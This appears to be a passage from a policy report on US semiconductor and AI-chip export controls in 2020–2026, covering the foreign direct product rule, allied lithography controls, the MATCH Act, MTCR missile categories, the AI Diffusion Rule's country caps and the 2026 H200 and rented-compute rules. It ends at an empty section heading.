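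The US government announced the version for Russia and Belarus in February 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed the Ukrainian border, according to Learn Export Compliance's *understanding the foreign direct product rule*. BIS added versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers in October 2022, and one for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. A version for model weights, created in January 2025, ended with the November 2026 rule.

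| **Version** | **Foreign products covered, April 2026 text** | **Covered destination or buyer** |
|---|---|---|
| **Huawei, August 2020** | Anything made with listed technology or equipment | Designated companies, as buyers or as users of the item |
| **Russia and Belarus, February 2022** | Anything on the American control list, plus further listed goods | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
| **Advanced chips, October 2022** | Listed AI chips, computers and related technology | Anywhere |
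| **Supercomputers, October 2022** | Anything made with listed technology or equipment | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| **Chipmaking equipment, December 2024** | Listed tools, including any that contain a chip made with listed equipment | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |

The equipment version traces American influence the furthest. It can cover a Dutch machine because of a single Taiwanese chip inside, if the factory that made the chip used listed American equipment. Nearly all modern machine tools contain at least one such chip.

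### Exemptions as a bargaining tool

BIS exempts close allies from some of these rules. One provision removes the de minimis threshold for certain lithography machines that will make advanced chips. A $60 million machine would normally need more than $15 million of controlled American content to fall under American rules, but under this provision any amount is enough. The provision does not apply if the country that first exported the machine "has this commodity specified on an export control list". BIS likewise exempted Dutch and Japanese tools from the licence requirement when it introduced the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

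An exemption of this kind gives an ally a reason to control a machine's export even if it would rather sell freely. If the Netherlands puts a machine on its own control list, Dutch officials decide who may buy it, rather than leaving a decision that American officials may make instead.

However, the lithography exception depends only on whether a country puts the machine on its control list, so a country could list it and then approve most license applications. The threat to withdraw the exemption also has to be believable. An ally that expects Washington never to withdraw it can keep it while conceding little.

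Washington has other inducements. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for a new group of chip-tool suppliers, cites a trade agreement with Taiwan. Taiwan must write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations in return for better access to the American market. The article also notes that American pressure supported CoCom, the Cold War export control group. Under a 1951 law, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that allowed exports of controlled technology to the Soviet bloc.

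The Commerce Department also uses the November 2026 rule to threaten countries that tolerate evasion. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it says it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system.

### The deal with the Netherlands and Japan

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light and so print coarser features. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, improve resolution with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can print still finer features by exposing the same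 layer of the chip several times, but this is slow and wastes many chips.

The American controls of October 2022 limited what American toolmakers could sell to China, but the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could still sell competing or complementary equipment. Washington therefore asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching restrictions. In January 2023, officials from the three countries reportedly reached an informal agreement to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. They have never published the details, though each country later announced its own controls. According to Just Security, the resulting rules for immersion machines ban sales of the most advanced models to China and require licences for older ones.

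*The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, examines what followed the agreement. Japan controlled a broad range of tools. The Netherlands began with advanced immersion machines and did not extend its controls to older models, or to measuring and inspection tools, until September 2024. Chinese companies bought those tools during the roughly 20 months between the agreement and the extension.

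Three gaps remain. Because the rules depend partly on the buyer's identity or stated purpose, a company that is not on a restricted list can buy a machine for ordinary chips and later use it for advanced ones. ASML can also service many of the machines already in China, which need specialized maintenance about every six months. And a barred buyer could order parts through other countries. The American Enterprise Institute considers parts the least urgent of these problems, because building a lithography machine from parts is much harder than buying a complete one.

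### How much did China buy?

Chinese customers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. It cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 most capable immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. Each machine can make up to about 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. The institute concludes that the 90 machines could support several million wafers of advanced chips, far more than Huawei needs.

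Huawei could meet its reported 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of its AI chips, with roughly six machines running at maximum output. This estimate assumes that each wafer needs 100 passes and holds 60 dies, of which only one in five works. Huawei would then need about 133,000 wafers, or 13.3 million passes. Even if the machines achieved only a fifth of their maximum output, 28 would be enough.

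These assumptions are crude, and most of the machines in China make ordinary chips. But if China already has so many machines, stopping new sales would do little to reduce Huawei's output for several years. Memory and chip packaging, which the American Enterprise Institute names as China's other bottlenecks, may limit production sooner. A ban on servicing would affect the existing machines more directly.

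It is uncertain how well such a ban would work. A pseudonymous lithography expert quoted by the Hindustan Times expects the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese firm that hopes to make its own. The firm could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. This prediction is untested, but it points to a trade-off, because the engineers who keep the machines running for ASML also monitor them for the company.

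The controls have still had an effect. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China, without extreme-ultraviolet machines, produces only 1–2 per cent as much AI chip capacity as the American-led supply chain. It also estimates that the 5-nanometre process that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is developing costs 40–50 per cent more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. The clearest success was thus the Dutch refusal in 2019 to license the export of these machines to China, which came from American pressure and an ally's own export licensing.

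### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress. The bill would make the threat implied by the exemptions explicit and set a deadline for it.

The Senate version would require the US government to negotiate first. Allied suppliers would have 150 days after enactment to adopt comparable restrictions, and the government could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. If negotiations failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on certain foreign-made equipment. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

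The US bill covers more DUV machines than current Dutch rules do. It also covers repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing licences, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

A companion bill, the Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act, would require the State Department to work with allies on common controls for the whole chip supply chain, including chemicals that current American rules largely omit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced both bills in late April.

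Neither was law in early December 2026. On 12 November three Republican committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act and three other export control bills as part of the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the MATCH Act's main sponsors, said she expected the act to be included. Congress was due to decide within weeks.

On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the bill's passage. A spokesperson for his ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany has objected too.

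### Speed and its price

The main argument for using American law is speed. The United States announced its Russia rule within a day of the invasion. Wassenaar can take years to add an item, and the Netherlands needed 20 months to carry out the rest of a deal it had already made. No other government can veto an American regulation. The threat of one may also get an ally to negotiate sooner, as the MATCH Act's sponsors hope.

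But a fast rule still has to work abroad. BIS's regulations require its officials to act consistently with the host country's laws, to the extent possible, when they check shipments overseas. Several versions of the rule also apply only if the seller knows where the product is going. Dutch customs officers can stop a machine at the port if exporting it would break Dutch law, but they have no duty to enforce an American rule that their government rejects. Just Security, which supports the MATCH Act, concedes that the foreign direct product rule has had limited effect on chipmaking tools without allied cooperation.

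Resentment makes that cooperation less likely. The Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Europeans suspect the United States of being too accommodating towards it. The United States is therefore asking countries that feel let down over Russia to make sacrifices over China.

The financial losses would be uneven. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Estimates of the revenue at risk range from $1–1.5 billion a year if ASML lost only its servicing work in China to $9 billion if it lost all its Chinese sales. Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials depend on China more than ASML does, so the bill would not simply protect American toolmakers.

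The complaint of favouritism is stronger for chips. According to IO+, Nvidia received permission to sell some advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Dutch politicians ask why ASML should give up sales to limit China's AI industry while an American company supplies it directly. The November 2026 rule has also hit companies in Israel, a friendly country. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers based there cannot qualify as "authorized", and those that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

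Foreign suppliers could respond by removing American technology from their products. Under the de minimis rule, they can do this gradually, and need only replace enough parts to bring American content below 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule is harder to avoid, because it still applies to a factory that has replaced nine out of ten of its American machines. A supplier that replaced all of them would escape the rule completely, and Washington would permanently lose its influence over that supplier. ASML is far from this point, since the light sources in its machines come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

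Chinese toolmakers have more reason to try to replace foreign equipment. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of the Chinese market rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026, and SMIC is already testing a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine. ASML's finance chief argues that the MATCH Act would speed up this shift. But the shift began under the existing controls and alongside China's own drive for self-sufficiency, so it does not show how much an additional ban would add.

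Other industries would also be harmed to some extent. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

### The 50 per cent rule

Companies on the Entity List, the American list of restricted buyers, used to be able to avoid the controls easily by buying through a subsidiary. A subsidiary with a separate legal identity was normally free to buy unless it was listed itself.

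The affiliates rule of September 2025 was meant to end this. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. As National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains, listed parties' stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 per cent of a third are enough to restrict it. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a listed company that holds 40 per cent of a subsidiary and appoints most of its board does not bring it under the restrictions.

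Indirect stakes also count. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 50 per cent of a factory, the factory is covered, even though the listed company's share of the factory's profits is only 30 per cent.

The affiliates rule would also extend the foreign direct product rule to more firms. If two companies on the Entity List owned 45 and 5 per cent of a foreign firm, and only the smaller owner was subject to the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule, that version would apply to the whole firm. Exporters in allied countries would have to investigate who owns their customers, because no official list would name all the restricted companies.

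None of this is currently in force. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason, but the date matches the trade truce with China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for a pause in China's controls on rare earths.

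That exchange weakens the case for relying on American law. Washington introduced the affiliates rule to stop evasion of its security controls, then set it aside in a bilateral bargain. An ally that had changed its own law to match would have been left with the stricter rule, and its exporters would have borne the losses.

### China's extraterritorial rules

China has applied the American technique to its rare-earth exports. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced controls that for the first time covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Under these controls, a manufacturer outside China could have needed Chinese permission to sell its own goods to a customer in another country.

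China paused these controls in November 2025 and on 9 November 2026 extended the pause until 10 January 2027, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. The American affiliates rule is suspended until the same date. China's pause also covers controls on exports of five rare earths and some battery materials. China still requires licensing for seven other rare earths, as it has since April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for the magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

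China separately banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban is suspended until 27 January 2027. General licensing requirements and a ban on supplying American military users remain in force.

China also adopted regulations in April 2026 that let it forbid companies operating in China to comply with foreign rules it considers an improper use of jurisdiction. If the MATCH Act passed and the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls, ASML could be breaking American law by repairing a machine in Shanghai and Chinese law by refusing to. Under BIS's regulations, complying with foreign law does not excuse a breach of American law.

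Just Security argues that allied agreement would remove the conflict. If the Netherlands restricted the repair under Dutch law, Washington would not need the foreign direct product rule and China would have no American jurisdiction to object to. This may solve ASML's legal problem, but China could still retaliate against the Netherlands. That risk is one reason the Dutch government hesitates to match American controls.

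## How do graded tiers work, from missiles to AI chips?

American rules grade countries, treating the same AI chip differently depending on whether the buyer is in Japan, Malaysia or China. A regime can also grade items, so that some goods face stricter treatment than others whoever the buyer is. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, grades items. In January 2025 the US government tried to grade almost every country for access to AI chips through the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later it announced that it was abandoning the rule.

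### Two categories of missile technology

The MTCR has 35 members, who share a set of guidelines and a control list called the annex, which divides items into two categories.

Category I contains the most sensitive items. The main test is whether a rocket or unmanned aircraft can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km, since the members regard a missile that can do this as nuclear-capable. The category also includes major subsystems and production facilities. MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* call for a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose. According to Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, approvals should be rare, and members should never approve exports of production facilities.

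Category II covers less sensitive items, such as propellants, special materials and small components. Many have civilian uses, and governments decide on exports case by case.

A larger product that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate the item. According to NTI, members also presume denial for any unmanned system, even one under the payload and range limits, if they have reason to believe that the buyer will use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

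### Trading payload for range

The 300 km limit applies to the range a missile is capable of, not the range its manufacturer advertises. A missile advertised as carrying 900 kg over 250 km may still reach the limit, because it will fly farther with a lighter warhead.

We can estimate how much farther. Suppose the missile weighs 1,500 kg without its warhead or propellant, and carries 3,000 kg of propellant. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn, its final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Its range is roughly proportional to the square of that speed.

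- With a 900 kg warhead, the masses are 5,400 and 2,400 kg. The ratio is 2.25 and its logarithm is 0.811.
- With a 500 kg warhead, the masses are 5,000 and 2,000 kg. The ratio is 2.5 and its logarithm is 0.916.

The lighter warhead raises the speed by 13 per cent and the range by 28 per cent, from 250 km to about 319 km. The missile therefore belongs in Category I, regardless of its advertised specifications.

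The same calculation can also exclude a missile. Another model with the same weights but a weaker engine might carry 300 kg over 320 km. With 500 kg it would reach only about 279 km, so it would stay out of Category I despite its longer advertised range.

Licensing officers in different countries can do this calculation and get similar answers, and the physics has not changed since 1987. The line is still reasonable for ballistic missiles.

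### Why the line stopped working for drones

Drones have fitted the MTCR's categories less well. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 300 km, so it meets the test for Category I. But it is much slower than a typical cruise missile and is designed to be reused. When the MTCR began, hardly anyone was buying large armed drones. By the late 2010s many governments wanted them, and China, which is not a member, was willing to sell.

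The United States first tried to change the regime's controls on some of these drones (Ford, 2020, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*). Members can amend the annex only by consensus. In July 2020, the United States instead adopted a national policy of treating selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, partly to increase sales, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

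The annex stayed the same. Ford, then the assistant secretary of state in charge of the policy, presented the change as a responsible way to implement the presumption of denial. The MTCR's rules allow this reading, because members apply the guidelines at their own discretion and even a strong presumption allows exceptions. But treating a whole class of drones as Category II goes further than making an exception for one buyer.

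Speed is a sensible way to tell a Reaper from a cruise missile, and a slow aircraft is easier to shoot down. But speed is unrelated to how heavy a weapon the aircraft can carry, which was the reason for the original threshold.

In September 2025 the United States loosened its policy again, announcing that it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft. The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, so the change cast doubt on whether such drones belonged under missile controls.

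Other members can now reinterpret the line for products they want to sell, and Washington would find it awkward to object. The MTCR's *Message 35th Anniversary*, adopted at the 2022 plenary in Montreux, still called the guidelines and annex "an international best practice benchmark". But the members held no plenary in 2025 at which to agree a new line for drones.

### Three groups of countries

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, those in entry 3A090.a, anywhere in the world. Depending on the destination country, licences were easy to get, limited, or nearly impossible to get. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.

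| | **Allied group** | **Middle group** | **Arms-embargoed group** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | The United States and 18 named partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Most other countries, including Poland, India and Switzerland | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran |
| **Large orders** | No licence application if the buyer signs a certificate | Licence normally approved until the country reaches its cap | Presumption of denial |
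| **Small orders** | No licence application | No licence application, and no effect on the cap | Small-order exception not available |

The location of a company's headquarters mattered as well as the destination. An Indian company's branch in Germany could not use the exception for allies, but a German company there could. A Chinese company faced a presumption of denial in either country.

The rule included a separate control on the weights of the most capable closed AI models, which favoured the same 18 partners.

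### How many chips did the caps allow?

The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so a buyer could not get around them by ordering fewer but faster chips. Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives the number of H100s that limit would have allowed.

| **Limit** | **TPP** | **H100s** |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-group country, total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,899 |
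| The same country, after giving the United States assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,798 |
| One buyer's small orders, per calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 39,982 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,859 |

These figures match the round ones published at the time. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives roughly 1,700 chips for small orders. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration moves ahead with much criticized AI diffusion legislation* gives 50,000 per country and 320,000 for an approved company.

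A country that bought newer chips with twice the H100's TPP would have reached its cap after about 24,950 of them. The cap applied to the total licensed to the country from 2025 onwards and did not reset each year. Once the country reached it, BIS would have refused further licences.

According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations, were small enough to need no licence. BIS counted all purchases by one ultimate parent company together, but ten buyers that hid their common owner could have abused the small-order exception to obtain about 17,000 H100s in a year. The main safeguards were the buyer's signed statement and a requirement that exporters notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 202 H100s.

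### The approved data centres

Companies could place far more chips in middle-group countries if BIS approved them as "validated end users". There were two kinds of approval.

A company from the allied group could apply for universal status. With one authorization, it could build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries, but BIS let it put no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

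An American cloud company that owns the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s must keep at least 500,000 at home. It can put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but only 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to use its full allowance. Using the full allowance would leave at most 250,000 for Japan, Germany and other allied countries.

Because these limits are percentages, the company's foreign data centres can grow only as fast as its total does. Once it has reached the limit in Brazil, it has to add about 93,000 chips elsewhere to add 7,000 there. So BIS could allow a lot of foreign construction while keeping most of the largest American companies' computing power at home or with allies.

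National status covered one company in one country and was open to companies from the middle group. By 2027 each company could have held about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the cap for its country's ordinary buyers, and these chips would not have counted towards that cap. In return, its government needed an arrangement with the United States, and the company had to report its customers and show how it could verify that its chips were still in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

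Both kinds of approval came with security conditions. Data centres had to pass outside certification every year, keep their servers in windowless rooms, and have either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, so those that wanted the larger allowance had to choose between American and Chinese technology.

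The cap of 50,000 chips thus limited only what a middle-group country could get without working through a company that Washington had approved. An approved company could run models for customers there, but it needed BIS's permission to train the most capable class of model.

### The case for the tiers

The United States already restricted chip exports to China. It added controls on more than 100 other countries because chips, and the models trained on them, could reach dangerous actors through those countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could support advanced military applications and powerful cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist in mass surveillance. BIS also argued that the same models could bring large benefits in areas such as healthcare and education if validated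 organizations ran them under secure conditions.

This reasoning supports security conditions for large data centres everywhere more directly than it supports the country groups. An insecure data centre in an allied country could also lose a dangerous model's weights, but a buyer there only had to sign a certificate, while a careful buyer in a middle-group country faced a cap.

### Objections and replies

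ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the affected countries strongly opposed the curbs. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits because the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The EU had good reason to complain. Only 10 of its 27 members were on the allied list, which included Belgium but not Luxembourg, although goods move freely between them. Membership in the export control regimes did not guarantee a place either. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 18 were in the allied group, 23 were in the middle group, including Poland and Switzerland, and only Russia was in the embargoed group. A government could therefore apply the shared control lists for decades and still rank no higher than one that had never adopted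 them.

Countries in the middle group could buy small quantities freely, double their caps by giving assurances and host approved data centres, so BIS could argue that the group was not a blacklist. The assurances had to be given to Washington, and when the rule was published, its list of countries that had given them was empty.

The uniform cap was also open to criticism because it allowed about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. This makes little sense as a way of sharing out a useful resource. It is easier to defend as a security measure, because a cluster of 50,000 chips is as powerful in Malta as in India.

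Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries to buy AI technology from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American suppliers. These companies stood to lose sales, but their concern was reasonable because a government planning a national data centre wants to know it can still buy chips in three years.

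The American Enterprise Institute's low estimate of China's AI chip capacity suggests that Chinese firms could not soon have filled many large orders, so buyers might have been slow to switch. Washington also had other ways to discourage buyers from switching. When BIS announced the end of the rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. This guidance may have done more to deter buyers from switching than a cap on American chips would have done to encourage them.

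Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice-president, called the rule a "200-plus page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, TechTarget reports. BIS accepted comments before companies had to comply, but only after publishing the finished text. The rule was also complex, since a data-centre company had to track its owners, suppliers, customers and chips in every country, and a company with national status needed a new authorization for each country it entered.

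BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence from buyers' behavior that the caps would have reduced diversion, as one side predicted, or driven countries to China, as the other did.

### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, reports that the agency's reasons included the burden on industry and the diplomatic tension with countries relegated to "second-tier" status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a replacement that would share AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

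The rule of 19 November 2026 formally ended the caps. They had remained in the published regulations for the 18 months after BIS said it would ignore them, and companies relied on that statement. Older licence requirements, including those for China and most of the Middle East, applied throughout.

The US continued to grade countries after the Diffusion Rule ended. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced AI chips before the November rule added five more. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule's text cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason for adding them.

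### What keeps a tier in place

A tier for items lasts if its technical line keeps separating dangerous goods from ordinary ones. Payload and range have done this for ballistic missiles for almost four decades, but not for drones. For AI chips, the line would need revising much more often. A TPP threshold that catches only the best chips today will catch ordinary ones in a few years, and a fixed cap will amount to a shrinking share of the computing power that the largest developers use. BIS planned to review the country caps every year after 2027. A regime that decides by consensus might not manage yearly reviews, and its members could then reinterpret the line for themselves, as the United States did with drones.

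A system that sorts countries into tiers should give each country a reason for its placement that it can accept, or at least answer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) comes closer to this by requiring full-scope safeguards, because a state knows what it must do to buy a reactor and inspectors can check whether it has done so. The NSG's exemption for India shows that members may waive such a condition for an important partner, but other states can still work toward meeting the condition and use it to criticize the exemption.

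The Diffusion Rule named its favoured partners and offered the others a higher cap, but it published no test for joining the top group. A regime could set one that requires, for example, a working licensing system, customs records good enough to trace chips, and a willingness to let inspectors visit data centres. Poland could then apply by showing that it met these requirements. Allies already in the top group would have to pass the same test, and some of them might not want inspectors.

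## Do shared lists lead to shared licensing decisions on AI chips?

A shared control list settles which goods need an export licence, but each government sets its own policy on who gets one. If Japan, Germany and the United States agreed on identical technical thresholds for AI chips, a company in any of the three would need a licence to sell Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, to a customer in Shanghai. Japan could refuse the licence, Germany could ask for more information and the United States could approve it, all without breaking the agreement.

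The older regimes limit each member's freedom to decide on licenses by setting guidelines on when to refuse them. American and EU law both list AI chips, but the US and EU have no such guidelines in common for them.

### One entry, several answers

Even within one country, listing a chip does little to determine whether an export licence will be granted. When BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it required licences for exports of the same chips to China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, among others. According to Mondaq, it presumed denial for China but approval for Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, unless the buyer was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

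The EU has a common list, but national authorities decide whether to license each export. A Dutch or Irish exporter must apply for authorisation to ship a listed chip to China. The chip entry does not require officials in The Hague or Dublin to refuse, and they weigh factors such as sanctions, foreign policy and the risk of diversion.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but more and faster memory. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell it to China with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, kept the chip on the list but changed the licensing policy. BIS now reviews applications case by case, with no presumption either way, for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.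 A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so chips designed later to fit just under the limits are excluded.

Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from them. The total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product's launch.

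Other conditions concern the chip and its buyer. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, and must explain how it will secure the chips and screen remote users. The exporter must name every intended remote user located or headquartered in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass the weights of models trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

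The volume limit for China is generous, and it rises with American sales. If American customers had received a hypothetical 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China. By comparison, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group country such as Poland buy about 50,000 chips of that power over three years without special approval.

The conditions could keep the chips away from the Chinese army if buyers tell the truth, but they do not exclude a civilian company that wants to train a frontier model. BIS says the change is needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and case-by-case review lets officials collect information about Chinese data centres that they would not get by refusing every application. But a government that listed these chips to slow China's AI industry as a whole would have little reason to approve a sale to such a company.

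The US government collects its quarter of the proceeds through a 25 per cent tariff, in force since 15 January, on certain AI chips that enter the country but are not meant for the US technology supply chain (Mondaq, 2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is charged when the chips arrive from abroad, before testing.

None of this guarantees sales, and Mondaq's January analysis called China's willingness to accept the chips uncertain. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but that forecast doesn't show how many chips will ship, because one application might cover a few hundred chips and another 100,000. Only company or customs figures can provide that number. American law generally keeps individual licence applications confidential, so allies can read the new policy more easily than they can see how officials apply it.

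### What the change means for allies

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial when somebody ships the same chips to China from another country. So the Taiwanese company in the earlier example, whose chip falls under American law because of one etching machine, cannot get case-by-case review for a direct sale to China. A Japanese dealer with H200s stored in Osaka cannot get it either.

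The table applies the January policy, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips, to one Chinese company headquartered in Shanghai. In the last two rows, the data centre holds 10,000 H200s.

| **Transaction** | **American licensing policy** |
|---|---|
| An American exporter ships H200s from the United States to Shanghai | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| A Japanese dealer ships H200s from Osaka to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
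| An American exporter ships H200s to the company's branch in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| A data centre in Japan buys chips and will rent 1,000 H200s to the company | Case by case |
| The same data centre will rent it only 500, and has no other Chinese customers | No licence needed under the data-centre rule |

The third row reflects where the company is headquartered, which matters wherever the chips go. The same company may therefore have a better chance of buying a chip for Shanghai than for Malaysia. This makes some sense if BIS thinks it can monitor a declared buyer in China more easily than a subsidiary elsewhere, but BIS does not give that reason in the rule.

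Washington had spent three years urging the Netherlands and Japan to sell China less chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch complain that ASML gives up sales to China while Nvidia makes them. Washington could defend treating chips and equipment differently on two grounds, though neither resolves that complaint. A finished chip wears out and goes out of date, whereas a lithography machine lets China make chips for years, so a government might allow chip sales but block sales of the machines. Chinese companies that can buy American chips may also buy fewer Chinese ones.

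Allies could respond by approving more exports without removing anything from a list. A Dutch official who licensed a few more machines would be using the same discretion as BIS. Outsiders might not notice for some time, because the published controls would not change.

### Renting instead of buying

BIS's second large change of the year, an interim rule of 19 November 2026, tightened policy by extending licensing to chips for data centres that supply too much computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the term. The rule covers the same kinds of chips as before, and the new term does not imply that any system has reached a particular level of ability.

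The limit is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer order more than twice as much without a licence. WilmerHale reads the limit as applying to the combined total that all covered companies receive. On that reading, three Chinese customers each renting 300 H100s in one data centre would put the centre over the limit, at about 14.2 million TPP.

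Each site has its own limit unless it is linked to others, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and use all 7,000 to run a trained model for its customers. Training one large model across them would be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would bring them under a single limit.

760 chips is a modest number for training. The chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would take these chips just over two years. A company below the limit could still adapt an existing model or train a smaller one.

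BIS reviews applications above the limit case by case. The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. Under the exemption, a Chinese social media company can rent any number of chips to choose which videos its users see, but it cannot also run a chatbot on them.

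### Knowing the customer's customer

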